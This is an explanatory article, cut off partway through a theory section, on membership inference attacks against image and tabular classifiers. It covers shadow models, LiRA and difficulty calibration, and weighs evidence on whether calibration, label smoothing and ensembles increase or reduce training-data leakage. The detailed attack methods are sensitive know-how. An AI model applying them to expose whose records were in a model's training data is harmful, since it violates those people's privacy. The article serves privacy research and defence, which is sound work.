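# How a model's calibrated confidence can reveal its training data

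## Confidence, calibration and membership inference

A membership inference attack tries to tell from a machine-learning model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. The attacker already has the record, but learning that it was in the training data can reveal something private. Suppose a clinic trains a model to choose the dose of a drug, uses only the records of its own patients with one disease, and lets outsiders query the model. An insurer who has someone's blood results, and can establish that the model was trained on them, then knows that this person has the disease. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) gave much the same example in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, which brought the attack to machine learning. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, trace the idea to earlier work in genomics,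 where Homer and colleagues showed that published statistics about a DNA database could reveal whether a particular genome was in it.

Official bodies now take the risk of membership inference seriously. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology counts such attacks as violations of confidentiality in a report cited by Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025) in *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*. A presentation by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) lists resistance to membership inference among the things to test when a developer claims that a model is anonymous.

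The attacker's main evidence is usually the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Users also need this confidence to decide when to double-check an answer. Researchers disagree about how making it more trustworthy affects what attackers can learn, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what each side measures.

### What a confidence score means

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For each class it computes a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

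$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities come out at 67%, 24% and 9%. The model answers with the top class, and its confidence is 67%. (Language models can also state a confidence in words, which they produce by a different route.)

Nothing in this arithmetic guarantees that such answers are right 67% of the time. When they are, and the same holds at every other level, the model is calibrated:

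$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = s) = s \quad \text{for every } s$$

No finite set of predictions can test this at every value of $s$. The usual substitute, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, adopted as their main measure, is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Here is an invented example with 100 predictions:

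| Average confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points |
| 55% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 9.5 percentage points. The model is overconfident in the top group and underconfident in the bottom one. These errors add up instead of cancelling because ECE uses absolute gaps.

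This model is right 74 times out of 100. A second model with the same accuracy that reported 74% confidence for every input would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would be useless because users couldn't tell which answers to check. Its scores would lack sharpness, which is variation in confidence from one input to another. An attacker would also learn nothing from a constant 74%, so a low ECE alone doesn't show how much a model's scores reveal.

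Guo and colleagues found that neural networks had become worse calibrated as they became more accurate. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, the confidence of an old five-layer network roughly matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but its confidence was far too high. They preferred to fix this with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number, fitted on data held out from training. This never changes which class has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses temperature scaling as a baseline when comparing the calibration of different models.

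### Why confidence runs higher on training data

Developers normally compute a model's ECE on new data, but the model usually behaves differently on its training records, the members. The familiar sign of this is the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on new data from the same source.

A model's confidence can differ much more than its accuracy between members, the records in its training data, and non-members, the records outside it. Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one record is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the true label $y$. If a model already classifies a training picture correctly with a probability of 90%, its loss is 0.105. Raising the probability to 99% cuts the loss to 0.010 without changing the predicted label. Guo and colleagues point out that once a network classifies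 nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence. Training does this directly for members, but affects non-members only as far as they resemble members. In their 110-layer network, the loss on test data got worse late in training even as the test error fell from 29% to 27%.

A model's loss can be many times higher on non-members than on members even when the accuracy gap is modest. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, that reached 99.9% accuracy on its training data and 93.6% on new data. Its average loss was 0.0032 on members and 0.2272 on non-members, 71 times as high. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of 99.7% and about 80% on the true label. When they trained with more heavily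 altered copies of the pictures and other standard remedies for overfitting, the accuracy gap shrank only from 6.3 to 4.7 points, while the loss ratio dropped from 71 to 1.9.

### The membership inference game and its scores

To compare attacks, researchers use a game that Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, set out in an early form:

1. A challenger draws a training set from some population and trains a model on it.
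2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads it picks a record from the training set, on tails a fresh one from the population.
3. The attacker receives the record, with its true label, and may query the model.
4. The attacker guesses which way the coin fell.

The attacker may also know the population well enough to draw similar data from it. In *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) further assume that the attacker can use the target's architecture and training algorithm. They describe this as a worst case that real attackers can approximate, for instance by renting the same machine-learning service.

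Most attacks give each record a score and label it a member if the score exceeds some threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members flagged, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members flagged. The attack advantage is TPR − FPR, which is zero for guessing and one for a perfect attack. It equals twice the attacker's accuracy in the game, minus one. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Plotting TPR against FPR for all thresholds gives the ROC curve. The area under it, the AUROC, is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing.

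Advantage and AUROC are both averages, and Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that attacks shouldn't be judged by averages. They compare two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, and the second is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have the same accuracy, but the first completely exposes a few people, while the second is practically useless. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

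Base rates are another reason to evaluate attacks at a low FPR. In the game, half the records are members, but in practice most people an attacker might check were never in the data. Suppose 1% were. An attack with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40% has an advantage of 0.2, yet only 1.5% of the people it flags are members. With a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 0.1%, the advantage is half as large, but about 50% of those flagged are members. Some results in the dispute over calibration, including the bounds that Zhu and colleagues derive, concern the advantage, so they may not hold at low FPRs.

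### From the gap attack to LiRA

The simplest attack ignores confidence and guesses "member" whenever the model's answer is correct. Its TPR is then the model's accuracy on training data and its FPR is the accuracy on new data, so its advantage is exactly the generalisation gap. Yeom and colleagues proved this as a special case of a more general result about loss. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (Watson, Guo and colleagues, 2021) used this gap attack as a baseline. It was right 78.4% of the time against CIFAR-100 models with 93.8% training accuracy and 37.3% test accuracy, but only 50.6% of the time against a model of handwritten digits with accuracies of 99.0% and 98.9%. The attack can never identify members with confidence, because its FPR equals the model's test accuracy, which is high for a good model.

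A generalisation gap is therefore enough to leak some membership information, but Yeom and colleagues also proved that a leak can occur without one. They constructed a training algorithm that uses a secret key to plant query-and-answer pairs for each training record. The resulting model generalises almost as well as one trained normally, but anyone with the key can tell almost perfectly whether a record was in the training data. This requires a malicious developer, but it shows that a small gap does not prove a model is private.

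In the threshold attack, the attacker looks up the probability the model assigns to the record's true label, which equals the model's confidence whenever the model answers correctly, and labels the record a member if that probability exceeds a fixed cut-off. Carlini and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 model with 92% test accuracy. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but at an FPR of 0.1% its TPR was 0%. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which the attack ranked as most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it was always right to label them non-members. Very high confidence is weak evidence of membership because some pictures are easy to classify. A model can assign 99.9% probability to the correct label of a plain photograph of a ship that it has never processed before.

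Shokri and colleagues had already developed a more elaborate attack using shadow models, which imitate the target but have training records the attacker knows. They trained another network to distinguish the shadow models' outputs on members from their outputs on non-members. They tested the attack on a model built with Google's prediction service from 10,000 Texas hospital stays to predict 100 medical procedures. Half the records tested were members. For nearly all the procedures, most of the records the attack labelled as members had been in the training data, and for more than 20 procedures, over 85% had. These experiments showed that the threat was real, but the models were badly overfitted by later standards, and the attack still compared all records within a class on one scale.

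Watson and colleagues corrected directly for easy records by subtracting the average score that reference models, trained on other data from the same source, give the same record from the attack's score. If the target model gives an easy picture 99% and the reference models give it 98%, the difference on the logarithmic scale is 0.01. If the target gives an odd picture 90% and the reference models give it 30%, the difference is 1.10, so the odd picture is a much better candidate for membership even though the target is less sure of it. This correction is called difficulty calibration. In this literature, a "calibrated attack" is usually one that adjusts for how hard each record is, which is unrelated to whether the target model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) likewise uses "calibrating" to mean adjusting an attack's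 threshold to each sample.

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, takes the idea further by modelling the spread of the scores as well as their average. For a given record it works like this:

1. Train many shadow models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the record and half without.
2. Ask each for the probability $p$ of the true label, and convert it to $\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Raw probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, while the converted values roughly follow a normal curve.
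3. Fit one normal curve to the "in" models and another to the "out" models.
4. Query the target, and divide the height of the "in" curve at its value by the height of the "out" curve. A large ratio indicates a member.

Suppose the target model gives a record 98% confidence, so that $\phi$ is 3.89. If the "in" models centre on 4 and the "out" models on 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, the likelihood ratio is about 65 and the record is probably a member. For an easy record, the "in" models might centre on 4.2 and the "out" models on 4. The same 98% then gives a ratio of 0.96, which is almost no evidence either way. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics, justifies using a threshold on the likelihood ratio, because no other test does better at the same false-positive rate. LiRA only approximates this test, since it reduces each model to a single number and assumes normal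 distributions.

Carlini and colleagues re-ran the older attacks alongside their own on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold (Yeom and colleagues) | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Trained attack network (Shokri and colleagues) | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Difficulty calibration (Watson and colleagues) | 59.1% | 1.3% |
| LiRA (Carlini and colleagues) | 63.8% | 8.4% |

Going by accuracy, nobody would bother with difficulty calibration. At the low-FPR end it is the step that makes the attack start to work.

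LiRA requires a lot of computation. The CIFAR-10 result used 256 shadow models, which took about six minutes each to train, although the same set can be used to test every record in the dataset. A version that needs less computation trains only "out" models and tests whether the target's confidence is unusually high for a non-member; it reached 7.1%. The attacker's data need not overlap with the target's, but the attack is weaker if the data comes from a different source. Hiding the training settings doesn't protect much against the attack, at least for models adapted from a pretrained network. Pradhan and colleagues recovered nearly the full strength of the attack by choosing settings that made the shadow models' scores resemble the target's.

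Using LiRA, Carlini and colleagues also found that more overfitted models were generally more vulnerable, but that some pairs of models with identical generalisation gaps differed a hundredfold in TPR at 0.1% FPR. Vulnerability also varied between individual records. Deliberately mislabelled images were the easiest to identify as training data, since a model is unlikely to give a wrong label a high probability unless it was trained on that exact example.

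LiRA remains the state of the art for attackers who can train enough shadow models, according to *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026). Its success depends heavily on the target model. Against the CIFAR-10 network with the 71-fold loss ratio, Jebreel and Sánchez measured a TPR of 10.3% at 0.1% FPR. The remedies for overfitting cut the TPR to 2.7% and raised test accuracy from 93.6% to 94.1%. Starting from a network pretrained on other images cut the TPR to 0.5% and raised accuracy to 97.0%. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, had found that more accurate models were easier to attack. The most likely explanation is that the accuracy gains had different sources, since larger networks can fit their own training data more closely, whereas pretraining adds knowledge from other data.

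Most evaluations let the attacker set the threshold using knowledge of the target's actual members. Jebreel and Sánchez also tested attacks without this knowledge, setting thresholds from shadow models and aiming for an FPR of 0.001%. For the network with the overfitting remedies, the attack's membership predictions were correct 91% of the time on average when 10% of candidates were members, and 67% when 1% were. Across their experiments, the ratio of test loss to training loss closely tracked LiRA's success, unlike the accuracy gap.

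## The case that better calibration exposes training data

A threshold attack works only if members and non-members of the training set receive different confidence scores. Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021) argued in *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks* that overconfidence often hides this difference. An overconfident network reports scores near 100% for its training records but also for many non-members, so the attacker mistakes many non-members for members. Calibration lowers the scores on non-members, which exposes the difference.

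Suppose a network classifies all of its training pictures correctly but only 60% of new ones. If it reports 99% confidence for every picture, it is badly overconfident on new ones, but an attacker learns nothing from its scores. To be calibrated on new pictures, it must report 60% confidence on average for them. Developers measure calibration on new data, so its confidence on the training pictures need not fall and might still average 99%. The lower scores that warn users about doubtful answers would then also help an attacker identify pictures that were not in the training data.

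### False alarms from an overconfident network

To show how many false alarms overconfidence causes, Hintersdorf and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 network on 12,500 CIFAR-10 pictures. It classified every training picture correctly and 69.4% of new ones. They tried three attacks on it. One used the network's highest score, one used the entropy of all its scores (how evenly they are spread), and one fed the top three scores to a small neural network. They set up each attack on a single shadow model with the same architecture and training procedure as the target.

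The three attacks performed about equally well. The maximum-score attack identified 92.3% of members but also flagged 44.8% of non-members. The model's average confidence was 100.00% on the falsely flagged pictures, against 88.7% on the non-members that the attack correctly rejected. No threshold could have separated the falsely flagged pictures from the members.

The attack also flagged pictures from other sources, none of which were in the training data:

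| Pictures tested on the CIFAR-10 network | Flagged as members |
|---|---|
| Artificial pictures generated to resemble CIFAR-10 | 51.6% |
| Cat portraits | 44.9% |
| STL-10, a similar collection of photographs | 32.7% |
| House numbers | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 test pictures with their pixels shuffled | 58.4% |

Hintersdorf and colleagues concluded that earlier research had overestimated the threat, and that there might be no meaningful membership inference attack. The artificial pictures are their best evidence, because anyone can generate an unlimited number of them and an attacker can't easily filter them out.

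The broader conclusion is too strong, though. All three attacks apply the same rule to every picture. LiRA instead accounts for how easy each picture is to classify, and it can identify some CIFAR-10 training pictures with very few false alarms.

### The theorem on scaled inputs

Hintersdorf and colleagues also proved that multiplying almost any non-member input by a large enough number makes a score-based attack flag it as a member. The theorem applies to networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, or leaky ReLU units, which shrink them. It builds on an earlier result by Hein and colleagues about confidence far from the training data.

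The proof has three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. Multiply all the pixel values of a picture by a factor $\delta$. Since the number of regions is finite, the scaled picture eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there as $\delta$ grows. From then on, the gap between the two highest logits is $a\delta + b$, where $a$ is positive for almost any picture.
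3. The softmax function turns a growing gap into a confidence that approaches 100%. Any attack that flags scores above a fixed threshold below 100% must eventually flag the picture.

With two classes, $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, the original picture gets a confidence of 62%. Multiplying the picture by 10 raises the confidence to 99.3%, and multiplying it by 20 raises it to 99.995%. When Hintersdorf and colleagues multiplied CIFAR-10 test pictures by 255, the maximum-score attack flagged 99.8% of them.

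The theorem requires unbounded inputs, but real pixel values have a fixed range, and a service can reject anything outside it. The theorem also covers only ReLU networks, although an EfficientNet, which isn't one, behaved similarly, with the attack flagging 91.0% of its scaled pictures. For attacks that pass the scores to a second neural network, the evidence is experimental, because that network could in principle reject some very confident predictions.

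The theorem has a more basic limit as evidence about privacy. An attacker who wants to know whether a hospital used a particular scan will submit that scan, and has no reason to multiply it by 255. The theorem also holds for any ReLU network, including one that is well calibrated on ordinary pictures, so it can't show that calibration makes training examples easier to identify. That claim depends on experiments.

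### What happened when they calibrated the networks

The main experiment used ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, and Stanford Dogs, a collection of photographs of 120 breeds. Hintersdorf and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of pictures, and trained it further on 8,232 dog photographs. They then compared this standard network with versions they had calibrated in two ways.

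Label smoothing changes the targets during training. Normally, the target is a probability of 100% for the correct breed and 0% for the other 119. With a smoothing factor of 0.1, the target becomes about 90.1% for the correct breed and 0.08% for each of the others. Once the network gives the correct breed in a training picture a probability of 90.1%, any higher probability increases the loss, so training no longer pushes its confidence toward 100%.

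The Laplace approximation works on an already trained network. It treats the final layer's weights as uncertain, places a normal distribution around them, and averages the predictions over the plausible values. The averaged confidence falls when these values lead to different predictions, which happens especially for inputs far from the training data.

They also tried L2 regularization, which penalises large weights during training. They used it as a defence against the attacks, but it affected calibration too. The table gives the results for the maximum-score attack, with ECE measured on test data:

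| | Standard | Label smoothing | Laplace | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 98.48% | 99.62% | 98.48% | 74.05% |
| Test accuracy | 59.69% | 64.65% | 59.62% | 48.15% |
| ECE | 25.09% | 5.80% | 5.63% | 11.86% |
| Attack TPR | 83.97% | 81.83% | 83.87% | 56.66% |
| Attack FPR | 38.97% | 24.00% | 38.68% | 39.16% |
| Attack AUROC | 78.12% | 85.63% | 78.15% | 61.84% |

Consistent with the argument, label smoothing made the attack more effective. The attack caught almost as many members with far fewer false alarms, so its advantage rose from 45 to 58 percentage points. The distance between the score distributions of members and non-members doubled. Greater overfitting in the usual sense can't explain this, because the generalisation gap shrank from 38.8 to 35.0 points. A developer who checked only accuracy and ECE would have seen both improve and missed the greater exposure of training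 data.

The Laplace approximation doesn't fit this pattern. It reached a slightly lower ECE than label smoothing, but the attack's AUROC did not change. If better calibration were enough to expose members, this network should also have leaked more.

L2 regularization fits even less well, since it more than halved the ECE and also made the attack much weaker. But it cost 11.5 points of test accuracy, so few developers would choose it. The low AUROC also flatters it as a defence. The simple gap attack would have an advantage of 25.9 points against this network, compared with 17.5 for the maximum-score attack. (Hintersdorf and colleagues tried temperature scaling as a defence too, with a temperature so high that it ruined calibration while weakening this attack.)

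The same comparison on the CIFAR-10 network gave much the same result. Label smoothing cut the ECE from 24.02% to 13.33% and raised the AUROC from 77.50% to 87.10%. The Laplace approximation cut the ECE further, to 8.65%, but the AUROC fell slightly, to 75.26%. False alarms also fell, from 44.8% to 28.2%, but that doesn't by itself make the attack more informative, because it also caught far fewer members, 63.9% instead of 92.3%.

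All these figures come from a single random seed, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the networks were retrained. The 0.03-point difference between the standard and Laplace networks is not meaningful. The effect of label smoothing is harder to dismiss as chance, since the AUROC rose by 7.5 points on one network and 9.6 on the other, and the other two attacks also improved.

Another weakness of the dog experiment is that the photographs in Stanford Dogs come from ImageNet, so the pretraining data may have included some of the pictures that the experiment counts as non-members. The CIFAR-10 experiment doesn't have this problem. For both experiments, Hintersdorf and colleagues didn't report the TPR at a very low FPR, the measure that matters most for identifying individual people.

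### Later tests of label smoothing

Other researchers have found the same effect of label smoothing, though not in every case. *Membership-Doctor* (2022), a broad comparison of attacks and defences, found that attacks were more accurate against label-smoothed models on almost all datasets. It attributes the leak to the scores that models give to the wrong classes, and cites a similar observation by Kaya and Dumitras.

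Label smoothing gives every wrong class the same small target, so the network learns to spread the remaining probability evenly over the other breeds for a training picture of a husky. On a new picture of a husky, it may give much more probability to the malamute, which looks similar, than to the poodle. An attacker can therefore recognise training pictures by their unusually even scores.

Hintersdorf and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this explanation. The attack that used the top three scores did no better than the one that used only the highest score against the standard network, but it did somewhat better against the label-smoothed network, with an AUROC of 89.05% compared with 87.10%. Part of the leak may therefore come from label smoothing itself, and other ways of calibrating a network might not cause it.

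Chen and Pattabiraman (2023), in *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, reported mixed results for label smoothing at an FPR of 0.1%. On Texas100, a dataset of hospital records, it raised the attack's TPR from 3.87% to 5.61%. On Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records, it appears to have lowered the TPR, which averaged 24.7% for undefended models and roughly 10% for label-smoothed ones across six training set sizes.

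The amount of smoothing also matters. Chen and Pattabiraman designed a defence that uses much softer labels than developers normally choose for accuracy. In one test, these labels alone cut the TPR from 14.37% to 4.76% with little change in accuracy. Since softer labels can reduce leakage as well as increase it, the results for a smoothing factor of 0.1 are weak evidence of what heavier smoothing would do.

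The choice of attack can also change the answer. In *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) checked whether attacks find the records most at risk. They used a memorisation score, which is the probability that a network classifies a record correctly when the record is in its training data, minus the same probability when it isn't. A high score means the network usually classifies the record correctly only if it has trained on it.

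Maximum-confidence attacks were worse at finding highly memorised members than at finding ordinary members, while LiRA's results agreed with the memorisation scores. Li and colleagues found that label smoothing improved the maximum-confidence attack on every dataset, but in their main evaluation, which relies on LiRA, the effect varied by dataset. This weakens the case considerably, because the original experiments used only the older kind of attack.

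The Darmstadt group later found that ordinary label smoothing makes a different kind of attack, model inversion, more effective (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023, *Be Careful What You Smooth For*). In model inversion, the attacker uses a classifier to generate pictures typical of one of its classes, such as the face of one person. Smoothing with a negative factor, which moves the training targets in the opposite direction, made these attacks less effective.

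### Ensembles reveal how many models agree

Developers can also get more useful confidence scores by training several networks and averaging their outputs. The networks in such a deep ensemble usually share an architecture and training data and differ only in their random starting weights. Rezaei, Shafiq and Liu (2021) found in *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble* that this averaging makes membership inference easier. They measured accuracy rather than ECE, so their results are only indirect evidence that better calibration exposes training data. But they identified a clear mechanism by which a more informative score can reveal more about that data.

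For a given record, suppose that $c$ of the $n$ networks choose the correct label and the other $m$ don't. The ensemble's score is

$$y_{\text{ensemble}} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{c} y_i^{\text{correct}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i^{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

where each $y_i$ is the score from one network. Members and non-members could differ in the scores of the correct networks, in the scores of the wrong ones, or in the number $c$. Rezaei and colleagues found that $c$ matters most. Nearly all the networks classify a member correctly, because they all trained on it, while a non-member divides them more often.

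Suppose an ensemble averages the confidence of ten networks, each of which gives the true label 95% when it is right and 10% when it is wrong. If nine are right about a member, the average is (9 × 95% + 1 × 10%) / 10 = 86.5%. If six are right about a non-member, the average is (6 × 95% + 4 × 10%) / 10 = 61%. A single network that classified both records correctly would give 95% to each, so the attacker couldn't tell them apart. The ensemble also classifies both correctly, but its scores differ by 25.5 percentage points.

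To test this explanation, Rezaei and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 pictures by how many of ten networks classified them correctly. Among pictures that the same number of networks got right, members and non-members had almost identical average confidence. The exception was pictures that most of the networks got wrong, few of which were members. A clear gap appeared only when they combined all the pictures.

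They then ran the difficulty-calibrated attack of Watson and colleagues against ensembles of different sizes. The table shows its TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, for ordinary averaging and for a fix they proposed:

| Networks in the ensemble | CIFAR-10, averaged | CIFAR-10, with the fix | CIFAR-100, averaged | CIFAR-100, with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78% | 0.78% | 0.54% | 0.54% |
| 2 | 2.42% | 0.32% | 1.52% | 0.23% |
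| 5 | 4.88% | 0.22% | 3.67% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 6.56% | 0.19% | 5.10% | 0.13% |

With averaging, the attack was eight or nine times as effective by this measure against ten networks as against one. In some experiments, confidence-based attacks improved even though the ensemble had a smaller generalisation gap than a single network.

The effect depends on the networks disagreeing. On Texas hospital records, census data and handwritten digits, they agreed so often that ensembling barely changed accuracy or leakage. Ensembles of underfitted networks also leaked little, but were less accurate. Ensembling often weakened an attack that ignores confidence and instead checks how easily small changes to the input alter the label.

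The fix, which Rezaei and colleagues call maximum agreed confidence, uses the average only to choose the label. The ensemble then outputs the highest confidence among the networks that chose that label. Accuracy stays the same, and no network needs retraining. In the example with ten networks, both records now get 95%. The fix fails if the individual networks are public, because an attacker can then average their outputs and recover the hidden signal.

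It is less clear that the reported number still works as a confidence estimate. Rezaei and colleagues first call it reliable because it comes from a real network in the ensemble, but later write that its usefulness for this purpose is unknown and needs more research. The doubt seems justified. In the example, four of the ten networks disagree about the non-member, which is a good reason for a user to double-check the answer, yet the ensemble reports 95% confidence. Taking the highest of several scores also tends to raise confidence, which would make an overconfident ensemble even more overconfident. The fix protects members by hiding the disagreement that made the averaged score informative.

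### Uncertainty estimates as extra output

Cresswell (2025) makes the most general version of this argument in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, which examines how pursuing any one of five goals for AI systems, including privacy and measuring uncertainty, can harm the others. Cresswell argues that uncertainty estimates add information to a model's predictions by design, and that this "broadens the attack surface". The argument doesn't depend on overconfidence or on a particular calibration method, because any output that helps a user judge an answer also gives an attacker more to analyse.

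The passage is short and comes from a position paper that deliberately concentrates on harmful interactions. The passage's only evidence is the work of Zhu and colleagues on prediction sets. A prediction set is a set of labels built to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A model might return "husky or malamute" for one picture and six breeds for another, and the larger set indicates more uncertainty. Cresswell cites Zhu and colleagues' experiments as showing that attackers succeed more often when they have such sets.

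But Zhu and colleagues treat a prediction set as giving an attacker less information than the full list of confidence scores. The effect on privacy therefore depends on what the service returned before. Adding a prediction set to a bare label gives an attacker more information, while replacing the full scores with a prediction set gives less.

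## The case that overconfidence exposes training data

A blurry photograph might show either a cat or a dog, so that even a perfect judge would give each label 50%. If a network gives "cat" 95% because its training data included that photograph with that label, the extra 45 points come from training rather than from anything visible in the picture. An attacker looks for this excess. On this view, a model exposes its training examples by being more confident about them than the evidence warrants, and making it less overconfident should protect them. Hintersdorf and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by looking at overconfidence on examples outside the training data.

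Both theoretical work and a defence support this view. Zhu and colleagues derived limits on what an attacker can achieve against models with a given amount of overconfidence. Chen and Pattabiraman built HAMP, a training method that makes a model much less confident, and measured how much it reduced the success of attacks.

### What the theory assumes

Zhu and colleagues consider an attacker who runs a likelihood-ratio attack like LiRA on a single record and can train as many shadow models as needed. The service may return one of three things:

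1. the full confidence vector, with a probability for every class;
2. the true-label confidence, which is only the probability of the record's correct label;
3. a prediction set, which here contains every label whose probability reaches a threshold $q$.

Three quantities determine how well the attack can work. The first is data uncertainty, $\epsilon_a$, which comes from noise in the data. If the correct label for inputs like this one has real-world probability $p^*$, then $\epsilon_a = 1 - p^*$. For the blurry photograph it is 0.5, and collecting more pictures wouldn't reduce it.

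Model uncertainty, $\epsilon_e$, comes from limited training data. Two models trained on different samples give the same record somewhat different scores, and the smaller the samples, the more the scores vary. The attacker doesn't know which sample the target was trained on, so this variation makes it harder to tell from a record's score whether the record was in that sample.

The third quantity is the relative calibration error:

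$$\Delta = \frac{E_{\text{in}}[p] - p^*}{p^*}$$

Here $E_{\text{in}}[p]$ is the average confidence that models trained on the record give its true label. If these models give the photograph's true label 60% on average when 50% is warranted, $\Delta$ is 0.2.

$\Delta$ concerns one record and only models trained on it, whereas the ECE that developers usually report averages over many new records. The theory assumes that models trained without the record give its label the warranted probability on average, so $\Delta$ is also the relative amount by which training on the record raises confidence in it. One would therefore expect a larger $\Delta$ to help the attacker. The useful part of the theory is how much it helps, and how the other two quantities change that.

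### A worked example

To get numbers, Zhu and colleagues assume that the confidence vectors follow Dirichlet distributions, a flexible family of distributions over lists of probabilities. The true-label confidence then follows a Beta distribution, the two-class version. A Beta$(a, b)$ variable lies between 0 and 1 and has a mean of $a/(a+b)$, and it varies less when $a + b$ is large. For models trained without the record, the distribution is

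$$\text{Beta}\left(\frac{1-\epsilon_a}{\epsilon_e},\ \frac{\epsilon_a}{\epsilon_e}\right)$$

and for models trained with it,

$$\text{Beta}\left(\frac{(1+\Delta)(1-\epsilon_a)}{\epsilon_e},\ \frac{1-(1+\Delta)(1-\epsilon_a)}{\epsilon_e}\right)$$

The main example has a calibration error of 0.2, data uncertainty of 0.5 and model uncertainty of 0.25. These values give confidence distributions of Beta(2, 2) without the record and Beta(2.4, 1.6) with it. The mean confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but the two distributions are wide and overlap heavily.

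The theory limits the attack advantage by measuring how far apart the two distributions are:

$$\text{advantage} \le \sqrt{D(\text{out} \,\|\, \text{in}) + D(\text{in} \,\|\, \text{out})}$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio when the first distribution is the true one. In the example, the two divergences sum to $0.4\,(\psi(2.4) - \psi(1.6)) = 0.211$, where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the log-gamma function. The bound is the square root of this sum, 0.46.

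The actual advantage is much smaller. The likelihood ratio at confidence $p$ works out as

$$\frac{f_{\text{in}}(p)}{f_{\text{out}}(p)} = 0.901 \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{0.4}$$

The likelihood ratio exceeds 1 when $p$ is above 0.565, so the best single cut-off for guessing "member" is 0.565. This catches 58.1% of members and falsely flags 40.3% of non-members, for an advantage of 0.18. The bound is about two and a half times that.

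Part of this slack is avoidable, because the proof uses a weak form of Pinsker's inequality, which relates the Kullback–Leibler divergence to the difference between two probabilities. The usual form would halve the bound to 0.23, which is reasonably close to the true value.

The bound is almost uninformative at low false-positive rates. If the attacker accepts an FPR of only 0.1%, the confidence cut-off rises to 98.2% and the TPR is 0.56%. The advantage is then less than 0.005, while the bound is still 0.46. Zhu and colleagues also computed the actual advantage at this FPR. It varies with the three quantities in largely the same way as the average advantage does, so their qualitative conclusions don't depend on the looser measure.

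### How the leak changes with calibration and uncertainty

The table below shows the effect of changing one quantity at a time when an attacker sees only the model's confidence in the true label. The last column gives the actual advantage averaged over all false-positive rates, as in the charts of Zhu and colleagues. This average equals the AUROC minus 0.5.

| | Bound | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
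| Main example | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Calibration error 0.4 instead of 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Data uncertainty 0.7 instead of 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Model uncertainty 0.5 instead of 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

Doubling the calibration error roughly doubles the leak. This is the theory's main support for reducing overconfidence.

In the table, the bound falls as data uncertainty rises because of how the theory defines calibration error, so the fall doesn't show that noisy labels protect anyone. $\Delta$ is relative, so a calibration error of 0.2 raises confidence by 10 points when the warranted probability is 50%, but by only 6 points when it is 30%. If training still raised confidence by 10 points in the noisier case, the bound would be 0.49, slightly higher than in the main example.

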